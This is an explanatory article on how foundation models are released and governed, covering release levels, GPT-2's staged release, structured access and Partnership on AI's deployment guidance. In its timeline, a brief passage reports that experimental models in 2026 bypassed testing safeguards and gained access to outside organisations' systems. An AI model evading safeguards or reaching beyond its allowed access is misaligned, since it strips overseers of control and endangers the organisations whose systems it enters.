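# Safe deployment of foundation models: from release decisions to downstream governance

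## What deploying a foundation model involves

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, such as much of the text on the internet, that other people can adapt to many different tasks. GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama are families of foundation models. The organisation that develops a model and first makes it available is called the provider. Deploying a model means putting it to real use in the provider's own work, in the provider's products, or in the products of other organisations that build on it. Safe deployment concerns how the provider gives others access to the model, what it checks beforehand, and what anyone can still do after something goes wrong.

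Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose it to convey that the model is an unfinished common base on which others build finished systems. They also meant it as a warning that any defect in the base passes into everything built on it.

### Weights, fine-tuning and hosted access

Today's models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

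A developer sets a foundation model's weights through training. In pre-training, the long first stage, the developer shows the network billions or trillions of examples with something left out, typically the next word of a text. The network guesses the missing word, and an algorithm compares the guess with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly to make the next guess closer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and they put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then makes the raw model usable. For example, people rate its answers, and further training favours the kind they prefer. The developer can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests at this stage.

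Training a foundation model produces a file of numbers. The file costs a great deal to produce but very little to copy, and anyone who has it can run and alter the model. Much of the debate over how to release models stems from these facts.

Altering a model usually means fine-tuning it, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples to bring out a particular ability. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a 2023 analysis by Davidson and colleagues in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A lighter method is to leave the weights unchanged and write a prompt, a set of plain-language instructions that the model receives along with the user's question. Another is to wrap the model in software, called scaffolding, that gives it tools such as web search.

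A customer can do all of this without holding the weights. With hosted access, the provider keeps the weights on its own computers, and people use the model through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning under this arrangement. A firm gives the provider its specialist data, the provider adapts and hosts the model on its own machines, and each use of the firm's product sends a request to the provider. The paper defines the quality of firm *i*'s fine-tuned model as *q<sub>i</sub>* = α + *V<sub>i</sub>*, where α is the quality of the base model and *V<sub>i</sub>* is what fine-tuning adds. The firm buys *V<sub>i</sub>* but has no control over α.

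A developer can both publish a model's weights and host the model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of Alibaba, which publishes weights and also charges customers to run the same models on its cloud.

### Training, internal deployment, release and use

People use "deployment" loosely, so it helps to distinguish four events. Training produces the weights. Internal deployment begins when the provider's own staff start using the model, perhaps to write code, before or without any public release. Bengio and colleagues remark that outsiders know particularly little about this stage. Release gives people outside the provider access, either to the weights or through an interface. Use occurs each time somebody sends the model a request.

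Completing one stage doesn't commit a company to the next. A company can train a model for research and never release it, and Bommasani and colleagues stress that deploying a model is a separate decision from building it. Deployment is also the decision that affects people most directly, because a model produces output only when someone runs it.

Users rarely interact with the bare model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and some processing of inputs and outputs. A system can be safer or less safe than the model inside it, so testing one does not show whether the other is safe.

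### The chain of actors, with a clinic at the end

Suppose a clinic wants an assistant on its website to answer patients' questions, such as whether to fast before a blood test or what to do about a missed tablet. WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) lists a "virtual health assistant" among the proposed uses of foundation models.

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) maps the actors between a published model and the people it affects. For the clinic's assistant, the chain might run as follows. A provider trains a general model and publishes the weights. An adapter fine-tunes it on medical text, as the makers of Meditron did with Meta's Llama. A hosting service stores the adapted model and runs it on request. An application developer, here a small software firm, writes the instructions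 (answer from the clinic's leaflets, send anyone with chest pain to the emergency line), connects the model to the leaflets and builds the chat window. The adapter and the software firm are both downstream developers, a term for anyone who adapts a foundation model or builds a product on it. The clinic buys the product and offers it to patients, who type in their questions.

An answer may also concern someone who never sees the screen, such as a child whose father asks about a dose of fever medicine. Srikumar and colleagues list medical patients both as users and as "AI subjects", who stand outside the chain. That seems right, since a patient may or may not be the person typing.

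With published weights, what each of them can see and change looks roughly like this:

| Actor | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Its own training data and test results; none of the clinic's traffic | Later versions of the model, but no copy already out |
| Adapter | The weights and its own medical examples | The weights |
| Hosting service | Requests and answers on its machines, as far as contracts allow | Which models it runs, and for whom |
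| Application developer | Its instructions, the clinic's leaflets, conversation logs | Instructions, filters, the choice of model |
| Clinic | Conversations and complaints | What the assistant is for, and whether it stays on |
| Patient | The answer | The question |
| Person the answer concerns | Usually nothing | Nothing |

If the software firm uses a hosted model instead, every patient's question passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can monitor the traffic, block a request, change the model for all its customers overnight or close the firm's account. The firm doesn't have to run the model and never sees the weights. Srikumar and colleagues describe this as several roles collapsing into one, which may make it simpler to hold someone accountable but also limits what outsiders can see and centralises control. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025),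 an application that its developer has fitted to one model's quirks may also be costly to move to another.

Real chains are more complicated than either version. Some steps run in parallel or never happen, one company often holds several roles, and a product may draw on several models. The coding tool Cursor, for example, combines models from several developers with its own instructions and tools.

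### Why deployment is hard

No one can list in advance everything people will use a foundation model for. The clinic's assistant has a specific purpose, so a tester can collect the questions patients ask and check the answers. The general model it is built on also drafts contracts and writes code, and its provider will learn of some uses only after they begin. Bommasani and colleagues observe that it is easier to reason about the social impact of a specific system with specific users than about that of a model that could be used anywhere. A model's abilities can also be unexpected. GPT-3 could take on a new task from a description in its prompt, although nobody had specifically trained it to do so or anticipated that it would.

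As a remedy, they proposed that the developer publish stand-in measurements for a representative range of uses along with the model, much as a manufacturer publishes a data sheet for a metal or a plastic. The idea is sensible, but a single sentence in the prompt can change how a model behaves, so its measured properties are less stable than those of a material.

What other people do with the model can also reduce or increase its risk. A filter in the clinic's application can block profanity from the base model. Fine-tuning can remove protections, sometimes by accident. Qi and colleagues (2023), cited by Williams and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can degrade a model's safety training. The adapter in the example could therefore fine-tune the model only on harmless medical questions and still pass on a model that refuses less. Modifications can also make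 a model more capable, which is usually their purpose. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have.

A great many people are in a position to make such changes. Williams and colleagues put the number of downstream developers in the thousands in early 2025. The model library Hugging Face reportedly held over 900,000 models by then, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models had gone from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. (On those figures "thousands" looks conservative, though not every customer modifies anything.)

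Knowledge is scattered along the chain as well. The provider cannot foresee every modification, and the adapter may lack the information about the underlying model that it would need to check its own work. Srikumar and colleagues warn that responsibility can fall through the cracks. One tempting answer is to leave safety to whoever sits closest to the user, since they know the setting. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives a reason for caution: software suppliers have at times pushed risk management onto end users who had little practical control over the product. And some faults, such as a tendency to reproduce sensitive training data, are more reliably dealt with once, in the model, than separately in every application. (The EU's AI Act splits duties among model providers, system providers and deployers.)

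How a model is released also affects whether its provider can withdraw it. Suppose researchers find that a certain phrasing makes the clinic's assistant recommend dangerous doses. A provider that hosts the model can patch or withdraw it for everyone at once, but one that published the weights can do little more than release a better version and ask people to switch. Partnership on AI says in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* that after such a release, the original developers effectively cannot decommission the systems that others build with the weights.

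That permanence benefits the clinic. If it runs its own copy, nobody can withdraw or quietly alter the model, and patients' questions can stay in the building. WHO sees a risk that health systems may come to depend on models that nobody maintains for them, and a clinic with its own copy can at least pay someone else to maintain it. But if a person removes the safeguards from a copy, nobody can withdraw or alter that copy either.

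### Misuse, malfunction and wider social harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the clinic could face all three. Malicious use requires someone with bad intent, such as a visitor who persuades the assistant to write fraudulent messages in the clinic's name. In a malfunction, the system fails without anyone intending harm, for example by inventing a dose or omitting a warning. Systemic risks, as Bengio and colleagues use the term, come from widespread deployment across society, and the harm can build up even when each answer is acceptable. Doctors who grow used to a fluent assistant may check it less (automation bias) and lose skills they no longer practise, and patients may have less contact with clinicians. WHO lists all of these effects. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic" differently, to mean the risk of large-scale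 harm from general-purpose models.

Sorting the harms matters because they need different remedies. Closing an account stops a fraudster but doesn't prevent a model from recommending the wrong dose. Better testing may catch that error, but it won't do much about a profession's loss of skills, which no single provider causes or can repair.

These categories overlap. Srikumar and colleagues separate deliberate misuse from reckless use, where somebody acts out of ignorance. A clinic that let an assistant for appointment questions give drug advice would be an example of reckless use. They also show how many parties may be able to stop one kind of misuse, the creation of sexual images of real people without their consent. The provider can screen its training data, the adapter can add filters, the hosting service can remove models tailored to making such images, the application developer can build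 in detection and reporting, and social networks can limit the spread.

### From publication norms to agents

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it worried about misuse, and researchers disagreed over whether that was warranted. ChatGPT made a hosted model available to the general public in late 2022. In October 2023 Partnership on AI published its deployment guidance, and in November governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. In 2025, by the count of Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. AI agents, which use a model to plan and carry out actions through software tools, also became markedly more capable that year. In 2026 experimental OpenAI models bypassed their testing safeguards and gained access to systems at Hugging Face and other organisations.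 By November of that year several American banks were restricting what their own agents could access and how long they could keep working, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards*.

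## Forms of release and the control each leaves

A provider can keep a model secret, publish everything about it, or choose something in between, and these options leave it with very different amounts of control. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges them in six levels, using generative models (those that produce text, images or sound) that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Solaiman wrote the paper at Hugging Face, having earlier been lead author of OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2.

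| Level, with an example | What outsiders receive | What they can study | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed (Google's Imagen) | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Only what the provider shows them | Everything |
| Staged (GPT-2) | Smaller or more restricted versions first, more later | Whatever the current stage allows | Hold back later stages; it cannot recall weights already out |
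| Hosted (Midjourney) | A chat window or similar interface | Answers to their own prompts | Monitor, limit, patch, revoke |
| API (GPT-3) | Access for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | Behaviour across thousands of automated tests | Monitor, limit, patch, revoke |
| Downloadable (Meta's OPT-175B) | The weights, but not every component behind them | The inside of the model, and its behaviour after any change | Choose who downloads first and set licence terms; it cannot monitor, patch or revoke copies |
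| Fully open (BLOOM, from the BigScience research community) | Weights, training data, code and documentation | All of that, and how the data shaped the model | Set licence terms |

"Hosted access" in the wider sense covers both the hosted and the API level. The two levels differ mostly in what outsiders can learn. A person typing into a chat window can try a few dozen questions, while a researcher with an API can run thousands from a script. People ran an automated test suite built by EleutherAI, a research collective, through OpenAI's API to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind it. The provider has much the same powers at either level, including the power to withdraw the model. Meta took down the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days, after people pointed out risks such as disinformation.

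Once people can download the weights, they can switch off content filters without the provider noticing. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but Solaiman points out that a provider can hardly enforce it without seeing what users do. A provider can also restrict a hosted, API or downloadable model to selected people, which she calls gating. Gating works best when the provider hosts the model and can cancel an account, since an approved researcher who has the weights may send them to a colleague. Solaiman still considers gating a useful but imperfect obstacle.

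Staged release differs from the other levels because it is a schedule for moving between them. GPT-2, for example, was released in stages and would count as downloadable today. The schedule also fails if somebody leaks the model. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release.

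Until GPT-2, developers mostly published the prominent models that Solaiman tracked. Afterwards, large companies increasingly kept their strongest models closed, while language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open. Caution may explain some of this change, but she notes that many more large companies could by then build such models and keep them closed.

### GPT-2, released in four steps

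OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called this limited release an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. According to Bommasani and colleagues, OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

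| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for producing text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report and a template contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

(OpenAI's early posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

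Between stages, four research organisations studied the larger models under contract. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the terms. Partners could use the model only for agreed research, had to report every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. These terms gave OpenAI a good deal of control over the people checking its work. Bommasani and colleagues later recommended that audits take place during a staged release, with a neutral board choosing who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing access if their results are unflattering.

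Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In an early study, a person generated samples and chose which ones to show readers. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found the chosen samples credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said in the post releasing its 774-million-parameter model that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

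In the follow-up study, no human selected the stories. OpenAI generated 300 with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of one article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score out of 10, which averaged 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Some readers suspected fake news, but none indicated that they thought a machine had written their story.

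OpenAI said that the small increase made it more inclined to release the largest model. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. Most of the gain in credibility came with the 774-million model, which OpenAI had published in August, and the follow-up is dated October. A company that compares each stage only with the one before can take a series of small steps and end up far from where it began. (The study also rested on a single news story.)

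OpenAI's first detector for GPT-2's output used the frequencies of words and word pairs. It distinguished the output from human web text with 88% accuracy for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, where guessing would give 50%. By November OpenAI had fine-tuned another language model, RoBERTa, into a detector that was about 95% accurate on the largest model's text. OpenAI considered this too low for the detector to be used on its own. In August it had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

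When synthetic posts are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly human ones. Suppose a forum receives a million posts, 10,000 of them synthetic, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It flags 9,500 synthetic posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts come from people. At 99.9% accuracy, it flags only 990 human posts. An abuser can also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one detection method fell from 83–85% to 76%.

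Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist) and generated about 50 longer texts from each model. Keyword counts and topic analysis showed that the texts mostly kept to the ideology of their source. They sometimes wandered, as when one text from the white supremacist model attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to its theme. The study measured consistency, not whether the texts would persuade anyone. An existing detector missed most of the fine-tuned output but almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. The researchers therefore concluded that even one or two flagged texts in a hundred from a single account would be grounds for suspicion.

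This experiment is more relevant to the form of release than the credibility scores are, because anyone who has published weights can fine-tune them in the same way without asking permission. OpenAI had been publishing weights since February.

OpenAI nevertheless completed the schedule on 5 November by publishing the largest model's weights and code, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported. It had watched public forums for signs of misuse and found people discussing spam and phishing, but no code for either and no actual cases. Solaiman and colleagues concede that states and skilled criminals are much harder to observe, and mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. By November other developers had also released larger models. OpenAI said it kept to its plan partly to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

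### Was the caution justified?

From the start, critics thought the danger was overstated. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers one day after the announcement as largely negative. Many claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. The lack of visible misuse afterwards fits the view that the risk was small, but it doesn't settle the matter, since nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released the largest model in February. On the other side, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* questioned the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

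The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained more specifically that OpenAI had listed general risks without rigorously assessing them. EFF said this left independent researchers unable to study the risks, while powerful actors could rebuild the model anyway. It wanted OpenAI to give the full model to academics. OpenAI later gave it to four organisations through its partnerships, on its own terms.

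Others did rebuild GPT-2, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Students also succeeded. Connor Leahy at the Technical University of Munich planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. His copy matched the original in most technical details, but *Addendum* reports that it performed significantly worse. A group at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to prove that it could. One of its members, Vanya Cohen, argued in MIT Technology Review that withholding a model slows research on countermeasures more than it slows replication.

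The delay therefore gained months at most, roughly what OpenAI had claimed for it. In those months researchers produced the studies above, and OpenAI released sample outputs that outsiders could use to build detectors. In the same article, Peter Eckersley of Partnership on AI called the staged release a useful experiment, which seems fair. But it was a weak barrier, and it left no recourse if the last stage had turned out to be a mistake.

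### Structured access

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, proposed a way to keep control of a model after release. Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as an example because OpenAI had only chosen which information to give away. Shrinking a model weakens its harmless abilities along with the dangerous ones, and people could still alter the versions OpenAI had published.

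His argument starts from the fact that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool people can use. A provider can let people use the model without giving them the file, which he compares to giving someone a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

He thinks holding back part of the file works badly, because any amount of technical information that allows good uses also allows bad ones. Microsoft researchers feared that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would produce offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users either couldn't run it at all or found substitute code online and could run the full model.

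Under structured access, the provider sets what Shevlane calls use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what. Some are technical, such as a filter on answers, and others are procedural. A provider that doesn't want its model to diagnose illness could try to remove medicine from the training data, or it could vet customers and reject those who plan to use the model for diagnosis. The provider also needs to stop people from getting round these controls by retraining the model or building their own. A cap on queries, for instance, makes it harder for a customer to train a new model on the old one's answers.

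Under its early rules for GPT-3, OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged cases like social media posts individually. It discouraged developers from building open-ended chatbots, but a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions was probably acceptable. The developer could keep it to mathematics by placing a few examples before each user's question, including one in which the assistant declines to discuss an election. Since every prompt passed through OpenAI's computers, OpenAI could in theory notice if the developer later dropped the restriction. In late 2022, OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT. A provider can revise its rules because it has learned more or because its commercial interests have changed.

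Engineers can partly protect weights on a user's machine, for example by encrypting them or making the model fail if anyone alters it. Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle and prefers hosting. Today's trusted-access schemes, which give vetted users capabilities that the public cannot get, follow the same logic.

This control limits independent research. Someone who can only send prompts can't examine individual neurons, remove a component to see what happens, or check that the model behind the interface is the same one as last month. Shevlane suggests that researchers could send the provider a program that analyses the model, and the provider could run it and return the results. The provider could also give trusted researchers deeper access if they promise not to share information that would help someone rebuild the model. He leaves open how much access would reveal too much. Either way,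 researchers need the provider's cooperation, which they wouldn't need if they had downloaded the weights. Smaller developers, including many university laboratories, may also be unable to afford the infrastructure to host their models, so he proposes a shared hub that would host many developers' models and set access rules with the help of experts.

The arrangement also concentrates power in the companies that run it. Shevlane replies that governments could regulate who gets access, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He adds that publishing a model leaves each user free to use it as they like but gives them no say over how others use it. This is a good distinction, but the freedom still has value, especially to a user whose provider has just withdrawn the model they depend on. Until the outside institutions he has in mind exist, the company decides who gets access.

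### Availability is not access

Everything so far concerns what a provider makes available. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, argue that this is only half of the matter, because people may be unable to use what they are free to download. They divide access into three parts:

- Resourcing covers the hardware and money a person needs to run or adapt the model.
- Technical usability covers interfaces, APIs, licences and the skill required.
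- Utility concerns whether the model offers what the person needs, such as their language, the ability to read images, or adequate documentation.

The comparison covers four leading models from early 2025. Prices are in dollars per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the hardware costs exclude servers, electricity and staff.

| Model | Published weights | Chips to run a copy | Price for input / output |
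|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Yes | $200,000 to $300,000 | $5 / $16 |
| DeepSeek v3 | Yes | $256,000 | $0.27 / $1.10 |
| GPT-4 | No | Impossible for outsiders | $10 / $30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | No | Impossible for outsiders | $3 / $15 |

Llama 3.1 405B is an open model, but few can run it. Its 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000. The weights alone need 11 of these chips, and a twelfth provides room for the longest texts the model accepts. Storing each weight in 8 bits halves the memory the weights need and lowers the minimum to eight chips. Full fine-tuning takes 3.25 terabytes, or about 41 chips, at a cost of about a million dollars.

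Most people would therefore rent hardware or use the model through a hosting company. Hosting restores the ability to monitor requests and close accounts, but it gives that ability to the host rather than to Meta. At the prices in the comparison, a customer paid slightly more for the open Llama model from a host than for the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, a talk on the paper, Solaiman (2025) remarked that the expense keeps out some abusers as well as many researchers. A provider would be unwise to rely on expense to prevent abuse, because a well-funded group can pay and costs fall as developers learn to compress models. For example, DeepSeek trained small models to imitate its larger reasoning model, R1, and one with 8 billion parameters runs on a personal computer.

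Utility can matter more than either cost or openness. Llama's documentation lists eight languages but not Bengali, while the documentation for DeepSeek v3 and GPT-4 does include it. If a clinic's patients mostly speak Bengali, GPT-4 may serve them better through an interface than Llama would with its weights on the clinic's own machines. Bengali support also helps abusers who speak the language. Solaiman and colleagues warn that some languages are spoken mostly in places with few resources for monitoring, and social media companies have already failed badly in those places.

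ChatGPT is the opposite case, a closed system that anyone with a browser can use. Solaiman gives the example of the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump building on 1 January 2025, after working on his plan with ChatGPT. She attributes this more to the interface, which requires no technical skill, than to the model behind it. OpenAI hosted the model, so it could monitor such a user and cut him off, but it had to pick him out first, and a popular service may receive millions of requests a day. Loose filters let some dangerous requests through, while strict ones block harmless requests and give ordinary users a reason to go elsewhere.

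## Matching safety practices to the model and its release

After choosing a form of release, a provider has to decide which precautions to take. A filter on incoming requests suits a hosted chatbot but does little for weights that people run on their own machines, and a music generator hardly needs the tests required for a model with expert knowledge of biology. In October 2023 Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities, civil-society groups and media organisations, published *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a procedure for choosing precautions. A provider answers three questions on a website and receives a list of practices.

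### From three principles to a working group

The guidance had a much shorter forerunner. In June 2022 three companies that offered language models through APIs, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, issued a joint statement, which appeared in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). It had three principles:

- Prohibit misuse. The provider publishes rules against uses such as spam and fraud, and enforces them with limits on the number of requests, content filters, approval of applications before launch and monitoring.
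- Mitigate unintentional harm. The provider evaluates the model, reduces bias in the training data, trains the model on human feedback and documents known weaknesses, such as a tendency to write insecure code.
- Collaborate with stakeholders. The provider hires people from varied backgrounds, publishes what it learns about misuse and treats the workers who label data or review outputs decently.

The companies based these principles on their experience with APIs but hoped they would be useful for any form of release. The principles on evaluation and documentation are, since developers can do both before publishing a model's weights, but all the enforcement measures the companies named depend on requests or applications passing through the provider. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent messages of support. Percy Liang of Stanford University praised the first step but asked for more participation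 by universities and civil society, adding that the legitimacy of the process matters as well as the result.

The Partnership's process was broader and began in 2022 with a steering committee. According to Partnership on AI's *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety*, the committee included experts from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic, DeepMind, IBM and Meta. The Partnership held a workshop with IBM in April 2023, and people from more than 40 institutions eventually took part in the process. Madhulika Srikumar of the Partnership led the work.

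Of the fifteen people in the working group, eight came from technology companies (Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), five from research and policy institutes and two from the Partnership. The companies know what is practical, but they also have an interest in keeping the minimum easy to meet. Taking part did not commit them to anything, since the Partnership states that the text does not represent the views of contributors or their employers. The text keeps some wording from 2022 almost unchanged, including the advice on bias in training data.

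### The three questions

The provider first places its model in one of three capability classes. Meeting a single criterion for a class is enough to place the model in it, and a provider that is unsure between two classes should choose the higher one.

| Class | Criteria | Examples from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized narrow purpose | It serves a narrow, well-defined task; its abilities are less useful elsewhere; it carries a lower risk of misuse | Music generators |
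| Advanced narrow and general purpose | Its text, sound or images are hard to tell from the real thing; it could help with impersonation, disinformation or chemical, biological or cyber attacks; it is useful in many settings; it handles several kinds of data | Voice imitation, GitHub Copilot, scientific models, GPT-4, Claude, Llama |
| Paradigm-shifting or frontier | Its abilities go significantly beyond the state of the art; its size or computing resources greatly exceed current standards; it shows self-learning beyond existing AI; its provider lets it carry out commands or act directly in the world | "Extremely large multimodal models" |

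The criterion about acting in the world depends on what the provider connects to the model as well as on the model itself. If a provider adds an interface through which its hosted model can cancel a clinic's appointments, the model now counts as frontier, even though its weights haven't changed. This makes sense because a person can catch a wrong answer before acting on it, whereas a wrongly cancelled appointment is already gone. But the criterion covers actions through released interfaces or applications, so a provider that publishes only the weights and leaves others to add the tools could argue that it doesn't apply.

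Next the provider chooses a release type. "Open access" means the provider publishes at least the model's weights. "Restricted API and hosted access" covers any use through an interface the provider controls. Under "closed development", only staff and a few outside testers can use the model. A "research release" demonstrates an idea or technique and would need much more work before anyone could sell a product based on it.

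These types are coarser than Solaiman's six levels. They don't separate chat windows from APIs, or published weights from full publication of data and code. Staged release isn't a separate type, so the provider picks the type that fits the current stage and repeats the procedure at the next one.

A provider can publish weights as either an open or a research release. The Partnership reserves the research type for experiments and research artefacts of limited usefulness, and the other types for full production models meant for real-world use. A provider whose model falls near that line has to decide for itself which type applies. An advanced model gets 19 guidelines as an open release but only 10 as a research release, which is exempt from the guidelines on outside evaluation and incident reporting, among others.

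The last question is whether the release is a major update. An update is major if it drastically extends what the model can do, poses new risks that need evaluation, or meaningfully widens the range of helpful and harmful uses. Adding video to a text-only model or connecting a model to live databases would qualify. Answering yes adds no practices to the list, only a recommendation to go through the guidelines again "as appropriate".

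### What the provider gets back

The full set has 22 guidelines: five for research and development, six for the period before deployment, four for the period after it, and seven on societal impact that apply throughout. Most guidelines include baseline practices, which the Partnership calls the suggested minimum, and recommended practices that go further.

The number of guidelines depends on the combination. (The figure for closed frontier models comes from a checklist of November 2024, the others from the website.)

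| Class | Closed | Research | Restricted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized | 5 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Advanced | 5 | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| Frontier | 8 | 13 | 22 | No list |

Partnership on AI describes the guidelines as more extensive for more capable models and for more available releases. The counts mostly bear out the point about capability. They don't bear out the point about availability, since an open release never gets a longer list than a restricted one. The content of the practices changes more than their number does, as a comparison of baseline practices shows:

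| Guideline | Advanced, open weights | Advanced, restricted | Frontier, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | Includes attempts to get round the safeguards as outsiders could after release | No such attempts | No such attempts, but tests for novel risks |
| Safeguards | A licence that bans harmful uses; safety features that are hard to remove | Terms of use, identity checks, request limits, filters | The same |
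| Monitoring | Reading user feedback, for example on GitHub | Watching the deployed model for misuse and other problems | The same, plus risks from combining it with other models |
| Withdrawal | Criteria for ending hosting or changing the licence | Criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring the model | The same |
| Outside evaluators | Controlled access | Controlled access | Enough access, computing power and time to do the job |
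| Inspection by third parties | Recommended only | Recommended only | Baseline |

### An advanced model with open weights

The provider of the model behind the clinic's assistant would choose "advanced" and "open". Before release, it scans for new risks and secures its systems against leaks. It runs its own tests, lets outsiders test the model and commissions red teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. It publishes a "key ingredient list" that can include the model's size, architecture, computing power and approach to training data, and it writes instructions for downstream developers. Later it collects incident reports. It also assesses effects on human rights, measures environmental costs and provides ways to label synthetic images and sound.

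Most differences between the open list and the restricted one arise because the provider has lost control of the model. The provider can't monitor use directly, so it reads what people write in public forums. Because it can't retire copies, it plans when to stop supporting them. The environmental guideline is also narrower, covering only the impact of developing the model, since other people run it.

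To compensate, the internal tests are stricter. The provider should test whether someone could undo the safeguards after release, for example through further training designed to counteract them. This test is important for open weights, but leaving it off the lists for restricted releases of advanced and frontier models looks like an oversight, especially since the Partnership recommends it for specialized models with restricted access. Some providers also let customers fine-tune hosted models, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

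One baseline practice is to build in safety features that nobody can easily remove or bypass after release, which was more than engineers could reliably do. A year later, the open-weight checklist in Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* described research on such features as still at a fairly early stage. A provider may be unable to meet this minimum if it is read literally, though ordinary refusal training can satisfy a loose reading. The checklist also gives adapters, hosting services and application developers part of the work of preventing, detecting and responding to harm.

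### A frontier model with restricted access

This combination gets all 22 guidelines. Three of them appear on neither of the lists for advanced models in the comparison above:

- Responsible iteration. The provider forecasts the model's abilities before development, starts with smaller versions, tests for risks as it goes, and tries the model in a limited setting before considering full deployment.
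- A pre-systems card. Before research begins, the provider writes down its plans for training data, tests, safety evaluations and the development team. It gives the card to regulators where the law requires that. The Partnership also recommends a written "safety case" explaining why the model is safe enough to develop.
- Severe labour-market risks. The provider sets thresholds for disclosure with the help of experts and affected communities, assesses the likely effects on jobs and shares what it finds.

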